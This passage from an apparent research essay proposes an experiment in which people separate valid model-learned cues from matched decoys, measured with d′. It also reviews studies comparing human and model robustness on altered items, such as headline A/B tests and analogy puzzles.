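Combining results from different experiments to fill this gap would be misleading. The grandmasters were world-class experts who spent a long time on each puzzle and could check an idea by working out the next moves. The people who read about firefighters had two short stories about a job they probably knew little about, and nothing to check their ideas against. The difference in results may therefore be due more to whether people could check a cue than to whether the cue was true.

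## What experiment would test the human-competence criterion?

Researchers could test the criterion by showing the same people both valid cues and decoys (cues the researchers know to be invalid), without saying which are which, and measuring how well the participants tell them apart. The design proposed below combines parts of published studies, but the combination is untested.

### Knowing which cues are valid

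The researchers need to know beforehand whether each cue is valid or spurious, from evidence that does not depend on the participants' judgments. If those judgments determined which cues were valid, the participants would be right by definition.

The simplest experiment is to plant the cue. Adebayo and colleagues, who pasted tags into training pictures, call a signal spurious if it has no meaningful connection to the process that generates the data, and they say that deciding this ultimately takes expertise in the subject. The decision is easy for a tag that the researchers pasted in themselves. But planting mostly produces spurious cues, because it is hard to plant a valid cue that nobody knows about.

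Interventions can supply valid cues. In an A/B test, for example, a website randomly shows readers different headlines for the same article and counts the clicks. If two headlines differ only in one phrase, a reliable difference in clicks shows that the phrase affects clicks, whether or not people think it does.

Researchers can also check cues on new populations. The hypotheses about male and female retinas that failed on new photographs would make unusually realistic decoys, because people had formed them from the same highlighted images as the hypotheses that held. Some may have failed because the differences were real but too small for the samples to show, so researchers should use only those for which the measurements were precise enough to rule out a meaningful difference.

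### The steps

1. Extract cues from a model and confirm that it uses them.
2. Match each valid cue with a decoy that predicts the answer equally well in the training data.
3. Give people the task and record whether they use the cue unprompted.
4. Describe the cue to them in neutral words.
5. Ask whether it is relevant, and which answer it favours.
6. Teach people to use it.
7. Measure their accuracy on fresh items.

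Researchers could extract the cues with the method from *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), which studied classifiers that detect machine-written text. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. A language model read passages that activated each entry and wrote a short description, such as "the word 'thorough'". It then predicted from the description alone how strongly other documents would activate the entry. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues kept the descriptions that led to accurate predictions.

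Dugan and colleagues checked whether a classifier used a cue by having a language model rewrite documents to remove only that cue. They then compared the change in the classifier's output with the cue's calculated importance. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.69 to 0.81 for academic peer reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 for a more varied collection of texts. An experiment should therefore include only cues that pass this check individually.

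The descriptions can also be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of an entry that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", which a language model might describe as "Tom". In an informal check, about half the descriptions were at least somewhat too broad. A participant who rejected such a description might be rejecting something the model does not use.

The matching in step 2 prevents people from sorting the cues by how well they predict. Feng and colleagues point out that people examine examples one at a time, while artifacts become visible only across a whole dataset. Someone who saw a table of how often each cue went with each answer could spot the stronger cue without knowing anything about the subject. The table won't help if a valid cue and its decoy are equally common and equally often right in the training data. The two should also be about equally easy to see and to describe.

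Step 3 needs pairs of items that differ only in the cue. People whose answers change with the cue are using it, even if they cannot name it. Cues that most people already use should go into a separate analysis, because the criterion allows for discoveries of cues that people had not noticed.

The description in step 4 should omit which answer the cue favours and that a successful model relies on it, since hindsight might then make the cue seem natural. The researchers could measure this effect by telling half of the participants that an accurate model uses the cue, which would be true of the decoys as well. If hindsight has this effect, these participants should accept more cues of both kinds than the other half.

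Participants are also asked which answer the cue favours, because people can easily explain a link in either direction. If they call a cue relevant but guess its direction no better than chance, their judgement is weak evidence of its relevance.

Teaching has to come after the relevance judgments, because practice on the training data would make the decoys seem relevant. The fresh items should come from data in which the decoys no longer predict the answer. A comparison group should practise on the same examples without hearing about the cue. This would separate the effect of the cue from that of practice, which the chess experiment with grandmasters could not do.

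### Who should judge?

Since the criterion does not say who counts as competent, the experiment could compare ordinary speakers of the language, professional annotators, and experts in the subject. *A2RBench* (2026), a small precedent, had five doctoral students in computer science, five undergraduates in that field and five undergraduates in other fields solve the same 108 abstract puzzles. It treats the result as a baseline for different kinds of people and makes no claim about a single human level. This experiment would need more than five people per group, because differences within a group could easily hide differences between groups.

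The groups might differ because experts are better at telling valid cues from decoys, or because annotators who have seen many dataset artifacts are more suspicious of every cue. A useful measure has to separate these two explanations.

### Measuring discrimination with d′

Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") for this purpose. It comes from signal detection theory, which was developed for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen:

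d′ = z(share of valid cues accepted) − z(share of decoys accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. If people accept valid cues and decoys equally often, d′ is zero, whether they accept nearly everything or almost nothing. Using d′ this way assumes that the perceived relevance of valid cues and that of decoys follow bell curves of the same width, and that people accept any cue above their personal threshold. d′ is the distance between the two curves.

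Two invented results show how it works.

| | Weak result | Strong result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid cues accepted | 70% | 80% |
| Decoys accepted | 55% | 20% |
| Calculation | 0.524 − 0.126 | 0.842 − (−0.842) |
| d′ | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of accepted cues that are valid, if half of all cues are | 56% | 80% |
| Share of accepted cues that are valid, if a tenth of all cues are | 12% | 31% |

In the weak result, people accept most valid cues but also many decoys, so their approval raises the chance that a cue is valid only from 50% to 56%. A criterion that relied on such judgments would admit more than half of the accidental correlations it was meant to exclude.

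The strong result would support using human judgment as a filter, but that filter would still reject a fifth of the valid cues, so some real discoveries would fail the relevance condition. The last row also shows that if most of the unnoticed cues in a model are accidents, most of the cues that people accept will be accidents too, even with a d′ of 1.68. Human approval would therefore be a reason to investigate a cue further.

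d′ also depends on the decoys. Almost anyone would reject the release dates of Marvel films as a sign of illness, so equally absurd decoys would produce a high d′ and prove little. Researchers could also push d′ towards zero by choosing only the most plausible decoys. The fairest choice would be a random sample of the invalid cues that models have learned, with results for planted decoys reported separately.

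### How many people, and how many cues?

One person who judged 20 valid cues and 20 decoys would give a very rough estimate of d′. At the acceptance rates in the weak result, its standard error would be about 0.4, as large as d′ itself.

Adding people helps only up to a point, because they all judge the same cues. If a few of the valid cues are easy to explain, hundreds of participants will accept them, and the result will look much more certain than it is. Suppose acceptance rates vary from cue to cue with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 70% and 55%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the researchers would need about 33 matched pairs of cues if 30 people judged each cue. With 300 people per cue, they would still need about 29 pairs.

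This experiment would work better with many participants, since a person can consider a cue for the first time only once. Vision researchers can often manage with few. For example, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports 85,120 answers from 90 people, almost 950 each. In this experiment, each participant should see only one cue from each matched pair, so that nobody can answer by comparing the two.

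The analysis has to treat both the people and the cues as samples from larger groups. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) did the equivalent in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, a study of everyday reasoning, by allowing for differences between participants and between questions when they analysed repeated answers.

The researchers should also preregister the experiment by publishing the plan before they collect any data. The plan should list the cues, the evidence that each is valid or a decoy, their exact descriptions, the rules for excluding inattentive participants, and the lowest d′ that would count as support. Otherwise, a researcher who saw many experts accept a decoy could decide that it was valid after all, which would make the test circular again.

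### An example with headlines

A model could be trained to predict which of two headlines for the same article will get more clicks. The label comes from readers' behaviour, so the model may find patterns that no editor knows.

In *Words That Work*, Batista and Ross (2024) searched for such patterns in more than 60,000 headlines from over 32,000 A/B tests. They turned what a model had learned into hypotheses that people could read, then tested some of them on 1,600 other A/B tests and more than 5,000 social media posts. Describing physical reactions raised engagement, while focusing on positive aspects of human behaviour lowered it.

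The first of these could serve as a valid cue. The headlines in an A/B test may differ in several ways, so the researchers should first run new tests on headlines that differ only in whether they mention a physical reaction, such as "Man gasps as he opens old suitcase" against "Man opens old suitcase". Suppose that the headline with the gasp wins reliably, and that in the training data, headlines with a physical reaction beat headlines without one 60% of the time.

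The matching decoy might be naming a colour. Suppose the training data contain 300 pairs in which only one headline names a colour, and that headline won in exactly 150. The researchers discard 50 of the 150 pairs in which it lost. It now wins in 150 of 250 pairs, or 60%, because of how they selected the data. They also select pairs so that both cues occur equally often, then train the model on the reduced set. To check that the model uses both cues, they add a gasp or a colour to other headlines and see whether its prediction shifts. New A/B tests should confirm that colours make no difference to readers.

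A participant first chooses between ordinary headlines, including some that differ only in a physical reaction or a colour. Later, the participant reads a description of one cue from each pair of cues. For one pair, the description is either "Some headlines describe a physical reaction, such as gasping or crying" or "Some headlines name a colour". After each description, the participant says whether the cue is relevant to which headline gets more clicks, whether it raises or lowers the number of clicks, and how one might explain the opposite result. Finally, the participant learns to use a cue and predicts the results of new A/B tests. Accuracy should rise after learning the physical-reaction cue but not after learning the colour cue.

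Naming a colour is a good decoy because participants can easily reason that colours make a headline vivid. A participant who accepts the decoy for that reason has given a sensible but wrong answer.

Suppose experienced headline editors accept 80% of the valid cues and 50% of the decoys, while annotators accept 50% and 20%. Both groups would have a d′ of 0.84. The annotators would be stricter, but no better at telling valid cues from decoys. If ordinary readers had a d′ near zero, the criterion would work for headlines only if "competent" meant having an editor's knowledge of the trade, not just fluency in English.

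The editors must not already know the answers from published research. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) lists machine-generated hypotheses about headlines and marks whether earlier studies had proposed them. For example, the idea that surprising headlines attract readers is old, but the paper marks an effect of references to films as new. New hypotheses are better candidates for the experiment, once A/B tests have shown whether they are right.

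Batista and Ross also found a decoy that nobody had planted. Mentioning multimedia, such as a video or GIF, significantly raised engagement in one of their two settings and significantly lowered it in the other. A model trained only on the first setting would rely on a cue that has the opposite effect in the second. Whether the cue is invalid depends on the task, however, because it would still be useful to someone who writes only for the first setting.

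### Which changes leave people untroubled?

The criterion's third condition, consistency, needs a separate experiment to determine which distribution shifts competent people handle without difficulty. Researchers often decide this by intuition. *perturber* (2026), a tool for altering text, offers 68 changes in 11 families, including typos, odd formatting and rewording, all meant to preserve the meaning, but a change that preserves the meaning can still confuse readers.

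The most direct test would give people and models the same altered items. Researchers would choose competent participants by their scores on ordinary items only. If they also used scores on the altered items, they would exclude anyone who did worse on them, and competent people would be unaffected by definition. The researchers would set in advance the largest acceptable drop in people's accuracy, such as three percentage points. If the data rule out a larger drop, the change meets the criterion, and a model's failure on the altered items counts against the model. Finding no significant drop would not be enough, since a small experiment can miss a large drop.

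The comparison also has to be fair. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows from what it manages to show in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. The test with toys partly measures how well they control their hands. Firestone draws three conditions for fair comparison from research on vision:

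- Limit machines like humans. When researchers had to fool networks that received pictures through a simulated retina, the alterations became visible to people too, and a cat altered to look like a dog acquired doglike features.
- Limit humans like machines. A network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so people should choose from the same list, as they did in Zhou and Firestone's experiments.
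- Fit the task to each. People recognise objects in small patches of a picture until the patch shrinks past a certain size, when their accuracy suddenly collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but the researchers had chosen the patches for people. With patches chosen for networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed suddenly as well.

A difference that remains under fair conditions is more likely to be deep. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same, which people find trivial. Nine image networks stayed at or near chance even after training on the task.

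Millière and Rathkopf add that the way a researcher tests a language model can hide its abilities. A model may do worse when prompted to choose the more grammatical of two sentences than when the researcher compares the probabilities it assigns to them. Some models also need to write out intermediate steps. *Brittlebench* tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it treats the scores as a lower bound.

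Some of Firestone's conditions suit the third clause better than others. Giving people only a glimpse of each picture makes sense for comparing the mechanisms of sight, but researchers who want to learn whether a change troubles competent people should let them look for as long as they normally would.

### People and models on the same altered items

In Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 study, 90 people and 52 image models sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as chair and dog. The pictures came from 17 collections of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and images with added noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a pattern that interrupted further processing. The best models matched or beat people on most of the collections, but these results don't show how the models would compare with people who had more time.

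Using Cohen's kappa, Geirhos and colleagues found that the models still made different mistakes from people. A model could do this and still satisfy the third condition, which concerns only whether a system stays correct.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared people and GPT models on text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. In simple puzzles, people remained accurate, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. In harder puzzles, both people and models did poorly even with the normal alphabet, so those puzzles could not show much about either.

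Other researchers objected that a rearranged alphabet requires counting positions, which those models did badly without tools. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next or previous letter, but a puzzle can take several such steps. Lewis and Mitchell's number puzzles are less open to this objection. Moving the blank to a different place in the grid did not affect people's accuracy but sharply lowered the models'. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either.

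Those models are now old, and newer comparisons do not always favour people. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenes to complete. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. People and models did well on this version. When "on the stove" became "on the table", the soup should have cooled, but both often got it wrong. Overall, people were right 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-5.2 87%.

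Carelessness does not explain all of the human mistakes. When another 70 participants later saw some of the questions they had got wrong a second time, they tended to repeat their errors and even justify them. Many people had trouble with this one-word change, even though it looks like the kind that would not affect a competent reader. A model that fails on the soup question therefore does not violate the third condition.

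Some changes do leave people's accuracy nearly perfect. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) tests whether models that handle both images and text understand that an amount can stay the same when its appearance changes, as when someone pours water into a taller glass. Six people answered 98.35% of 864 questions correctly. Each task has a matched control in which the amount really does change, so a model that always answers "the same" cannot pass. These controls serve the same purpose as decoys in tests of people's judgments. *Word Form Matters* (2025) notes that people can still read words with scrambled inner letters and that language models also remain fairly accurate on them.

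A model can score lower because it favours one answer, even if it still has the information it needs. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96% to 99% of the items in three inference datasets after the nouns were removed. With the text intact, the two worst-affected models gave their most common answer to only 51% to 64% of items. Adjusting for this preference recovered up to 10 percentage points of accuracy in one case. A measure like d′, which separates discrimination from a preference for one answer, is therefore useful for the models as well as the people.

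### Results that would count against the criterion

The clearest evidence against the relevance condition would be a d′ close to zero in all three groups, measured on enough cues to rule out a useful value. People's approval would then provide almost no evidence of whether a cue is valid. If mentioning the model's success raised acceptance of valid cues and decoys by the same large amount, that would also count against the condition, because participants would be judging the model's record instead of the cue.

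Even if experts had a respectable d′, the criterion could reject most valid discoveries. If experts accepted 10% of valid cues and 1% of decoys, d′ would be about 1.04. Their rare approvals would be informative, but the criterion's allowance for patterns that people had not noticed would hardly matter in practice.

Human judgment might also be redundant. Researchers could test each cue under the shifts from the consistency experiment, use the results to predict whether it is valid, and then see whether adding the relevance judgments improves the predictions. If it did not, Millière and Rathkopf's reasoning would gain support, and the consistency condition could be enough on its own. If people caught decoys that still looked valid after the shifts, as someone might catch the source tag on the horse photographs, the relevance condition would be worth keeping.

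No such result could refute the criterion as a definition, because Ray Choudhury and colleagues could reply that human-level competence means relying on what people find relevant, even when people are poor judges of what works. But since they also require unnoticed patterns to be valid, a low d′ would show that they need some other way to establish validity. The experiment presents cues one at a time, so it could not settle what "predominantly" should mean.

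The experiment also could not cover cues that nobody can put into words. The patterns that reveal a patient's race in an X-ray are spread across the whole image, and a cue in text might consist of thousands of slight preferences for one word over another. Any short description would leave out most of such a cue, so a participant who rejected the description would not have judged the cue itself. Researchers could try to teach the cue through examples, as with the chess concepts, but that would not test whether people judge it relevant.
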